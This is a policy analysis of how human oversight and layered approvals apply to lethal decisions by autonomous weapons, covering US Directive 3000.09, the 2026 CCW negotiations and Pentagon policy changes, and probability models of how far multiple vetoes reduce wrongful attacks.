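# Human oversight and control of lethal decisions by autonomous weapons

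## Autonomous weapons, the people who decide, and the claim to be tested

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones, such as landmines and the automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles, have existed for generations. Newer ones include drones that circle over an area and dive on whatever matches a stored description of a radar or a tank. A person still has to switch the weapon on, and that person normally acts within a chain of politicians, commanders, lawyers and operators. One proposal for preventing misuse relies on this chain by requiring each lethal decision to pass through several people with different roles and temperaments, any one of whom could stop it.

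How well human oversight can work depends partly on the weapon. An operator may be able to call back a drone in flight but not a buried mine, so it matters which weapons the word "autonomous" covers.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

No treaty defines "autonomous weapon" yet, but the Red Cross and the US military use definitions that largely agree. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines the term as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its own sensors detect a signal (heat, movement, weight, a radar return) that fits a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence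 to do this. Another ICRC text, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, explains that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words. It also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot, and steer the missile over the last stretch, but the operator still chooses what to hit. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model".

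Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack decision to people. They fall outside the ICRC's definition, even if those people approve everything the software proposes.

Military writers also sort weapons by the human operator's role. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" if a person can watch and stop attacks, and "out of the loop" if nobody can do either once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, equates these categories with semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

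Actual usage is less consistent than that mapping suggests. Directive 3000.09 still counts a supervised weapon as autonomous, because it can attack without further input even though an operator can interrupt it. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), instead calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous" and treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The entry classifies the gun as out-of-the-loop even though a commander can turn it off, because a person is so much worse than the machine at monitoring and reacting.

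The loop vocabulary is also limited because it covers only the operator around the moment of attack. The proposal concerns a chain of people, most of whom have finished their work before anyone launches a weapon.

### A mine, a ship's gun and a drone

The landmine is the simplest case. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them. A soldier arms the mine and leaves, and a footstep sets it off days or decades later. Nobody chooses the victim or can stop the explosion, so the only human judgement is in deciding whether and where to lay the mine.

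A ship's automatic gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without waiting for an order. The ICRC lists such guns among autonomous weapons and notes that a human supervisor can cancel or suspend an attack, which would put the supervisor on the loop. *Warfare* classifies Phalanx as out of the loop. The disagreement is about time, because the supervisor's power to stop an attack is useful only if enough seconds remain to use it. These guns raise fewer concerns in other respects, because their targets are mostly projectiles and forces mostly use them where there are no civilians.

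The hardest case is a drone that homes in by itself after its operator picks the area. If the operator has watched a particular column of tanks halt on a road, and sends the drone there so that its seeker will find only that column, Directive 3000.09 classes the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition includes munitions that lock on after launch, provided crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field when it switches on. If the operator knows only that tanks sometimes use the road, and the drone attacks the first vehicle that fits the profile, it is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has chosen a class of targets and left the selection to the machine. The drone and its software may be identical in both cases. The classification depends on what the operator knows about the road, so an inspector could not determine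 it by taking the drone apart.

Diplomats argued over this point in September 2026, when experts from the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, settled a working description of autonomous weapons. In a UN transcript of the session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A formation that the attackers themselves have identified counts as a group chosen by people, but a category of targets does not if the system determines what to hit within it, and a weapon that works that way remains autonomous.

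Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and other states, together with the ICRC, had asked for the tighter phrase "group of specific targets" in place of "specific group of targets", according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a participant's account in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. Pakistan worried that a set of people defined only by a data profile, such as their clothing and what they carry, could count as a "specific group", which would put the weapon outside the rules. The account gives the example of a profile for soldiers (khaki top, backpack, long object in hand) that also fits a farmer with a tool over one shoulder. The looser wording stayed in the text. The chair's recorded explanation addresses part of Pakistan's concern but is not part of the text.

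### Meaningful human control

The control that people ought to keep is commonly called meaningful human control, which means having enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. States do not agree on how much is enough. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) found that most states were willing to accept that control should mean more than just being able to abort an attack at the last moment, but struggled to define it any further.

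The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in the 2025 CCW talks the US delegation objected that states read "meaningful human control" and its variants differently. That is a fair description of the talks, though "appropriate levels of human judgment" is hardly more exact.

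States disputed even the order of the words. The draft of 2026 had "human judgement and control"; the final text has "control and human judgement". According to OhmyNews, Egypt objected that control is meaningful only if judgement comes first, and that the new wording might let a state claim compliance after fitting a safety device to the weapon. The United States favoured the new order, backed by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland and Norway opposed it and, after days of pressing, obtained an extra sentence under which people, however they exercise control, must judge which measures the law of war requires and carry them out.

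The ICRC wanted more than this, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats predictable and reliable target selection as essential to meaningful control, with good reason, since nobody can answer for unforeseeable effects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability and explainability. Russia, in a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, wanted each state to decide the forms of control. That conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), so the standard remains undecided.

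The drafting reflects a disagreement about when humans must exercise control. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military-education site Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input in the earlier phases of a decision cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. Turkey stated the opposite view at the United Nations, saying that references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase. The disagreement matters for any scheme of several human checks, since most of the checks come before launch.

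### One attack, from the cabinet to the launch

Suppose the air force of a state at war wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers somewhere in a wooded valley. It has a drone that can search the valley for two hours and attack any launcher that fits a stored profile. A layer is a person or office that must consent to the attack or can stop it. A veto is one layer's power to stop the attack by itself.

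Political leaders decide whether to launch a military operation and what its aim is. They can forbid the attack, put the valley off limits or end the operation, although they will probably never hear of this particular drone. Below them, in Digital Watch's scheme, strategic command translates the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons. Officials somewhere in this chain write the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when and against whom forces may use force. These officials can exclude whole classes of attack, for example by banning autonomous weapons near villages, but they have no say over an individual flight.

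Intelligence staff and planners then nominate the target. For a guided bomb, this would be a particular launcher, but for this drone it is a profile, an area and a period. A planner who knows that displaced families are camping in the valley, or that the profile also fits a type of farm lorry, can object or remove the mission from the list. From this point on, everyone in the chain judges a description, and nobody approves the destruction of a specific object, because nobody yet knows which object it will be.

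The commander may consult a lawyer. Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but it does not require commanders to follow their advice. A lawyer can veto an attack only if national rules require the lawyer's consent. Otherwise, a lawyer's objection stops the attack only if the commander accepts it.

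The commander with authority over the strike has the most obvious veto in the chain. He or she weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and approves, postpones or refuses the strike. The operator comes last and can decline to launch, or report that the valley looks different from the briefing. After launch, the operator or a supervisor can still abort if the drone sends back video and accepts commands. If it does neither, no human can stop an attack for two hours.

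This is the deliberate version of the process. Militaries use dynamic targeting for targets that appear too late for full planning. It follows largely the same steps, but faster and with less room for analysis. The targeting process that Digital Watch describes does not cover fire in self-defence or in direct contact with the enemy. In every version, people keep the legal duties. The ICRC insists that those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that a human always makes the decision to launch, even if enthusiasts for the technology say the machine makes "decisions".

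### Three kinds of misuse

Misuse is an attack that should not happen, and it can start in three places.

The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. Its list of possible causes includes human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking. Autonomous weapons add the risk that the facts change between activation and strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus may be a lawful target when planners write the target profile but no longer one when the weapon finds it. For this reason, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

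Sometimes a person with authority wants civilians killed. A minister or general orders an attack on a village as a reprisal, or a government turns anti-personnel weapons on its own citizens. This can happen even when the intelligence is accurate and the equipment works perfectly.

Sometimes people without authority want an attack, such as an officer who fires against orders, a crew that has lost patience, or an intruder who has taken over the controls. The US directive guards against outsiders by requiring anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the damage that "unauthorized parties" could do.

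A layer that is strong against misuse from one of these directions can be useless against another.

| Layer | Error | Unlawful order from above | Unauthorised action from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with separate intelligence | Strong, if the intelligence really is separate | Weak: the facts may be right and the order still criminal | Weak: a rogue crew does not ask for analysis |
| Legal adviser | Limited to the facts that planners supply | Strong only if the attack needs the adviser's consent | Weak: nobody consults the adviser |
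| Launch code in the hands of senior command | Weak, unless command checks the facts afresh | None, if the holder of the code gives the order | Strong |
| Operator who may refuse | Strong, if the operator can see the target | Strong, if the operator is willing | None, if the operator is the one acting |

Adding people therefore doesn't guarantee protection. Requiring three more signatures from headquarters is a strong safeguard against a mutinous lieutenant, but not against headquarters itself. Some safeguards also reduce one danger while creating another. If senior command can launch the weapon directly, a crew can't fire it without permission but also can't refuse to fire it.

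### The claim in five premises

The claim is that several people with different roles and temperaments, each able to stop a lethal decision, can prevent the misuse of autonomous weapons. This claim depends on five premises.

1. Several people can each stop an attack. Without a veto, additional people are advisers or witnesses, and one determined commander can overrule all of them. The veto must also work on the weapon in question, which for a mine means before anyone lays it.

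2. Their mistakes are largely independent, because their roles, information and temperaments differ. The danger is shared failure: one cause, such as the same false intelligence, that makes several layers wrong together. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all rely on one mistaken report, the second and third approvals add almost nothing to the first.

3. They are willing to refuse. Against an unlawful order from above this carries nearly the whole weight of the claim, since the people who could stop the attack are subordinates of the person who wants it. A veto that its holder is too frightened, too loyal or too indifferent to use protects nobody.

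4. They have the time and information to judge. A brave and independent-minded officer who sees only a grid reference, or has two seconds to respond, is guessing. Autonomous weapons make this condition harder to meet because the decisive fact, what the weapon will actually hit, may emerge only after the last person has given consent.

5. States will keep these layers even if rivals do not. The other four premises could all hold in peacetime and lapse in the first month of a war, if a government concludes that its checks are losing it battles against an enemy that has none. A protection that disappears under that pressure would be missing when the weapons are in heaviest use.

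## The approval layers that military rules now require

The first premise, that several people can each stop an attack, depends partly on armed forces' written rules about who must approve what. The United States has published unusually detailed rules for autonomous weapons, which give several senior officials a veto over the weapon itself rather than over each attack. Once these officials have approved a type of drone, commanders can launch it repeatedly without going back to them, and most of the people who review each attack can only advise.

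### Approving the weapon

Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to put an autonomous weapon through two senior reviews. The first comes after engineers finish a preliminary design and before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces) must all approve. The second review comes before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for real operations rather than tests or exercises. The policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance. The directive has no procedure for outvoting a dissenter, so any one of the three officials at either stage can hold up the weapon, though they all work for the same secretary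 of defense.

At the first review, the officials mostly check plans. The design must allow for human judgement and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for more input. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. The second review requires evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission.

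The drone that hunts rocket launchers in the wooded valley would need both reviews. Officials could ask whether it reliably turns back at the edge of its area and how often it mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher. But the displaced families camping in the valley may have arrived years after the final approval, so officials could not have asked about them.

The Department of Defense also requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. Somebody has to judge whether a change is that large, and for software that engineers update every few weeks, that judgement may matter more than the original approval. The weapon must also be tested again after smaller changes in how it operates, for example through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service.

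A working group advises the three officials but has no vote. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the military's Joint Staff. The lawyers' position is slightly stronger, because the officials must verify that a legal review exists. The checklist for fielding a weapon does not require that review to be favourable, but another part of the directive requires the armed services to support only weapons consistent with applicable law. A negative legal opinion should therefore stop a weapon within the service that wants it, before the under secretaries see it.

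How often reviewers have used these vetoes is unknown. The procedure is public, but there is no public record of a reviewer using one. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews and go through ordinary procurement checks instead:

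- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only when the target is equipment. An autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets therefore needs the senior reviews unless someone waives them or the weapon is a landmine, which the directive does not cover.

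The first exemption is the hardest to police, because the same homing drone can be exempt or not depending on what its operator knows about the target. The Department of Defense goes by intended use. A weapon needs the reviews if it is meant to have an autonomous mode, even if it also has a non-autonomous one, and is exempt otherwise. Developers must document why they consider a weapon exempt, and they can ask the working group for an opinion but do not have to. After fielding, the combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region of the world, must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon in a way that would have needed approval, even though they are the officers who would gain most from such use in a hard fight.

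The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to change this by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for an update of the definitions. The CSIS proposal has merit, since software of this kind may influence thousands of attacks while one new drone influences a few dozen. But it would also overload the three very senior reviewers, who can't look closely at every revision of every targeting program, and their approval provides no real oversight if they sign without looking.

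In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The deputy secretary's consent then replaces six approvals. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause covers only the senior reviews, so the weapon must still be tested and reviewed by lawyers, as other parts of the directive require.

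Since the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* has required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, with a classified annex if necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier acts require notice of any change to the directive within 30 days and a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. These duties may make officials more careful, because committees can summon them and cut their budgets. But Congress learns of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has granted it, and by then the weapon may be in use.

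### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The reviewers apply a deliberately loose standard. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and explains that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. One argument for this flexibility is that a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile over open water calls for a different amount of human attention than a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. A single rule strict enough for the drone would prevent the ship's gun from firing in time.

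Some of the standard's requirements are concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the weapon, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained. People who authorise or direct an attack must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not specify how many people must consent, set a minimum time for thinking, or require anyone to look at the target before the weapon hits it. It also does not require that an operator be able to override every weapon, since operator-supervised weapons are only one type of autonomous weapon in the Department of Defense's definition. The directive comes closest to requiring an off switch by incorporating the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate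 systems that show unintended behaviour. A drone out of radio contact could presumably satisfy that principle only by shutting itself down.

The 2023 directive provides for autonomous weapons and sets out who may approve them, but it does not require a person "in the loop". In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that the use of autonomous capabilities under the directive has always involved a person "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is true only if the phrase includes a person who launches the weapon and then has no further part in the attack.

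The standard is flexible and sets no minimum level of human judgement, so its protection depends on whether three officials are willing to call a given level inadequate. Their successors may judge the same level differently.

### Who can stop a single attack

After a weapon is fielded, the decision moves to the people who plan and order attacks. Among them, the consent of the commander with authority over the strike counts for much more than anyone else's, and that commander can always refuse it. Higher commanders and political leaders can also refuse if they hear about the attack in time or have reserved the decision for themselves. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, US targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how forces choose what to hit, makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for compliance with the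 law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

Intelligence staff have a kind of practical veto, because they assemble the file on a target, and a target that nobody nominates goes no further. But they do not control the outcome once a target is on the list. A commander can ask for a second look, accept a weaker file than the analysts would like, or take a target from another source.

A commander who overrides the legal adviser takes a personal risk because the advice would be evidence in any later inquiry, so many commanders will treat a firm "no" as final. Saying no may also be risky for the lawyer, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in 2025.

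To estimate civilian harm, staff work out how far a weapon's blast will reach from its aim point, what buildings stand there and how many people are likely to be inside. Rules of engagement can require a more senior commander to approve the attack if the estimate passes a threshold, which adds a layer of approval, but the estimate doesn't prohibit an attack by itself. The calculation is much harder for an autonomous weapon because there is no aim point yet. For the drone in the valley, staff would have to estimate the harm from a strike anywhere in the valley at any moment in two hours, and a single average would hide the one farmyard where a strike would be disastrous.

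Operators are the last approval layer. They must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they have no right to block an attack merely because they think it unwise.

| Person or office | What they judge | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretaries and vice chairman | The weapon, before development and before fielding | A veto each, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
| Working group | The weapon | Advice |
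| Congress | Waivers and changes to the directive | Notice within 30 days, afterwards |
| Intelligence staff | The target | Advice, and control over what they nominate |
| Legal adviser | The planned attack | Advice, unless the rules require consent |
| Staff who estimate civilian harm | The planned attack | Advice; a high figure may send the decision upwards |
| Commander with strike authority | The planned attack | Veto |
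| Operator | The launch | Refusal of an unlawful order; abort, if the weapon allows it |

So premise 1 holds for the approval of weapons but largely fails for attacks. An ordinary attack needs the commander's consent and an operator willing to carry it out, and the commander decides how much influence other specialists have. Governments could change this without new technology. A defence minister could order that a lawyer and an analyst who has independently checked the area must both sign off before any autonomous weapon is launched. Requiring more senior approval for strikes expected to kill many civilians works on the same principle. The Pentagon's public rules for autonomous weapons contain no such order, and most of its changes in 2026 were meant to make approval faster.

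### The changes of 2026

The first change came in April, when the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without a public announcement. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report in NDTV describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter envisions a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter is a forecast and grants no new launch authority.

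Letting software start attacks while a person monitors them would change the effect of human inaction. If a person must start each attack, their distraction, doubt or absence prevents it, but the same distraction lets an attack started by software go ahead. The approval layer becomes much weaker, even though the officer, the screen and the organisation chart stay the same.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, adds material on reducing civilian harm, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may well describe current practice. The doctrine is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

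On June 5, President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense, also called the secretary of war, 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it also calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders at every level remain accountable. The memorandum does not mention the senior reviews or the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep or drop both and still claim to have followed it.

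The memorandum rules out the manufacturer as an approval layer. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The memorandum followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic insisted, against the Pentagon's wishes, that humans make the final decision to use force.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. As of early December 2026, no updated directive is public, and there is no public report that the Pentagon has issued one, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may simply be late. But part of the new policy could exist without outsiders knowing, because the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, and the law requires the Pentagon to notify the committees, not the public, when it changes the directive.

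Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that a possible rewrite worries him less than it worries others, because the armed forces will want reliable weapons in any case. He would rather see Congress put human decision-making about force into law. However, reliability protects only against error and does not stop a weapon from carrying out an unlawful order. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would give the phrase the force of law without making it less vague. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to write safeguards into that bill.

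The clearest example of a government making refusal harder is the Pentagon's new guidance on weapons that shoot down drones. Approval authorities are to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release printed in the Caribbean newspaper The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to a special task force, and if an official has not acted after 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. These details may have changed, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a new version on November 10.

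This is reasonable for defences against drones, because the targets are machines and a base that waits months for permission to defend itself may lose people. According to the release, the guidance does not change the rules for operational use. The method would be more worrying if the Pentagon extended it to weapons that attack people. Every official could still refuse approval, but would have to justify a refusal and would face a deadline, while the release describes no duty to justify an approval. Hegseth has also ordered the department to establish a pathway to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though the command is still only a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

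### The people behind the signatures

The quality of reviewers' decisions depends on the staff who prepare them. The directive requires reviewers to verify that the AI in a weapon is consistent with the department's ethical principles and with its plan for "Responsible AI", its term for making AI safe and trustworthy enough to use. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined progress on that plan. The plan has 64 lines of effort, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February.

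The office responsible had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts remained unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to let the services share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and had no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials told the auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. They thought they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

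In August 2025, according to GAO, the Pentagon made its chief AI officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. That under secretary approves autonomous weapons before development, and the AI officer sits on the group that advises on the approval. The AI officer, who used to report to the Pentagon's leadership separately, therefore now helps advise on a decision made by their own superior.

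The auditors also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each, including tools that identify targets automatically. Six respondents had identified risks in operational use. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four reported that their project's requirements did not match the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding in the way a formal instruction is. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. Nine of the 10 respondents had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

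The auditors caution that ten projects cannot represent all 378. They were also studying AI across the department, not the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the under secretaries may have excellent staff. Still, the under secretaries must verify, among other things, consistency with a plan that was barely more than half finished four years after the department adopted it. The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR in a story published by KJZZ.

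### France, the United Kingdom and China

Other governments mostly state a principle about which weapons are unacceptable. In a 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by military command. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons under conditions. The drone in the valley would probably count as partially autonomous, because its profile and area are fixed.

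Since 2022, British policy has opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As in the American standard, how much involvement is enough depends on the context, and people may exercise control by setting the limits within which the weapon operates, without watching it in real time.

China told the CCW in 2018 that the weapons of concern combine five features: they are lethal, act without human control through the whole process, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China has supported a ban on using such weapons, but hardly any military would want one. Under this definition, a drone with a working off switch falls outside the ban, even if its only supervisor is watching forty other drones. None of the three positions specifies how many people must approve an attack.

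## How much several vetoes reduce wrongful attacks, and what they cost

If a government requires more people to approve each attack, fewer wrongful attacks and fewer justified attacks go ahead. How far each number falls depends on how often the reviewers err and whether they err in the same cases (see premise 2). Reviewers' real error rates are not public, so any worked example must use invented ones.

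### Independent mistakes

Suppose n reviewers must each approve an attack, each wrongly approves a bad one with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. A bad attack then goes ahead only if every reviewer wrongly approves it, which happens with probability p^n. If each reviewer misses one bad attack in five (p = 0.2), one reviewer lets 20% of bad attacks through, two let 4% through, and three let 0.8% through, slightly fewer than a single expert who misses one in a hundred.

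Engineers multiply failure probabilities in the same way when they fit backup parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor, who studied redundancy in government. If a car's brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in 100, and three all fail one time in 1,000.

The psychologist James Reason pictured layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in each slice open and close at random, and that harm gets through only when they all line up. In a chain that approves targets, the analyst may be tired one day and the lawyer rushed another. But Reason also warned that mishaps are far from random, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If the holes tend to line up, p^n greatly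 underestimates the chance that all n checks fail.

### One false report, three approvals

Now suppose that in 10% of bad cases a single false picture deceives everyone, for example because an informer has named the wrong farm and every reviewer works from that report. Each person still errs 20% of the time overall, so nobody has become less competent. But 10 of those 20 percentage points now come from the false pictures. The other 10 must come from the remaining 90% of cases, so each person's error rate there is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. The share of bad attacks that three people approve is then

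0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^3 ≈ 0.101

That is 10.1%, more than twelve times the 0.8% for independent mistakes. A fourth reviewer would lower it only to 10.01%. Even a hundred could not lower it below 10%, because they would all believe the informer.

If a share s of bad attacks deceives everyone, and each person independently errs with probability q on the rest, then n people who can each veto an attack will still approve s + (1 − s) × q^n of the bad ones. Adding more people never brings the total below s, so even a small s matters. Suppose a false picture deceives everyone in 1% of bad cases, and each person errs in 20% of bad cases overall, including that 1%. Three people would then approve 1.7% of bad attacks, about twice the 0.8% they would approve if all their mistakes were independent.

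Reviewers can also fail together without any false report, because some wrongful attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of wrongful attacks are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each reviewer catches all the easy ones but misses 40% of the hard ones. Each reviewer's average error rate is still 20%, but all three miss the same attack in 3.2% of cases. For the drone that hunts rocket launchers in the wooded valley, the hard cases might come on days of low cloud, when the analyst, the commander and the operator are all unable to see who is camping under the trees.

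### The price in justified attacks

Vetoes also stop attacks that should go ahead. If each layer wrongly refuses 5% of justified attacks, and these mistakes are independent, three layers approve only 0.95^3, or 85.7%, of them and block the other 14.3%. Soldiers under fire from the launchers in the valley may die because of some of those refusals.

| Layers | Bad attacks approved if errors are independent | Bad attacks approved with 10% shared failure | Justified attacks blocked |
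|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% | 18.5% |

The last column also assumes that reviewers err independently. Reviewers who tend to refuse the same justified attacks block fewer of them in total than independent reviewers would, so shared errors reduce both the number of wrongful attacks that extra vetoes prevent and the number of justified attacks they block.

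*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses the same trade-off for organisations that choose between projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, as an attack does under a chain of vetoes. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept a project, even if another has rejected it. If two independent reviewers with the error rates above both had to approve an attack, they would let through 4% of bad attacks and block 9.8% of justified ones. If either could order an attack alone, they would let through 36% of bad attacks and block only 0.25% of justified ones.

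The choice between the two arrangements should depend on the split decisions, the cases that one reviewer would approve and the other would refuse. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that a second veto is worth having if going ahead in those cases would do more harm than good on average. That depends on how many proposals are bad and how bad they are.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrongful. If mistakes are independent, a second veto prevents 1.6 wrongful attacks on average and blocks 47 justified ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least 29 times as bad as blocking a justified one. A third veto prevents another 0.3 wrongful attacks and blocks another 45 justified ones, so a wrongful attack would have to be about 140 times as bad. With 10% shared failure, the third veto prevents only 0.1 wrongful attacks, and a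 wrongful attack would have to be about 450 times as bad.

Some people would accept even that last ratio if the wrongful attack might hit a crowded market, but few would accept it for a ship's gun over open water, where nearly all the gun's targets are missiles. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) reach the same conclusion for projects in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*: the best number of levels in a hierarchy rises as the proposals get worse and falls as each review gets more expensive.

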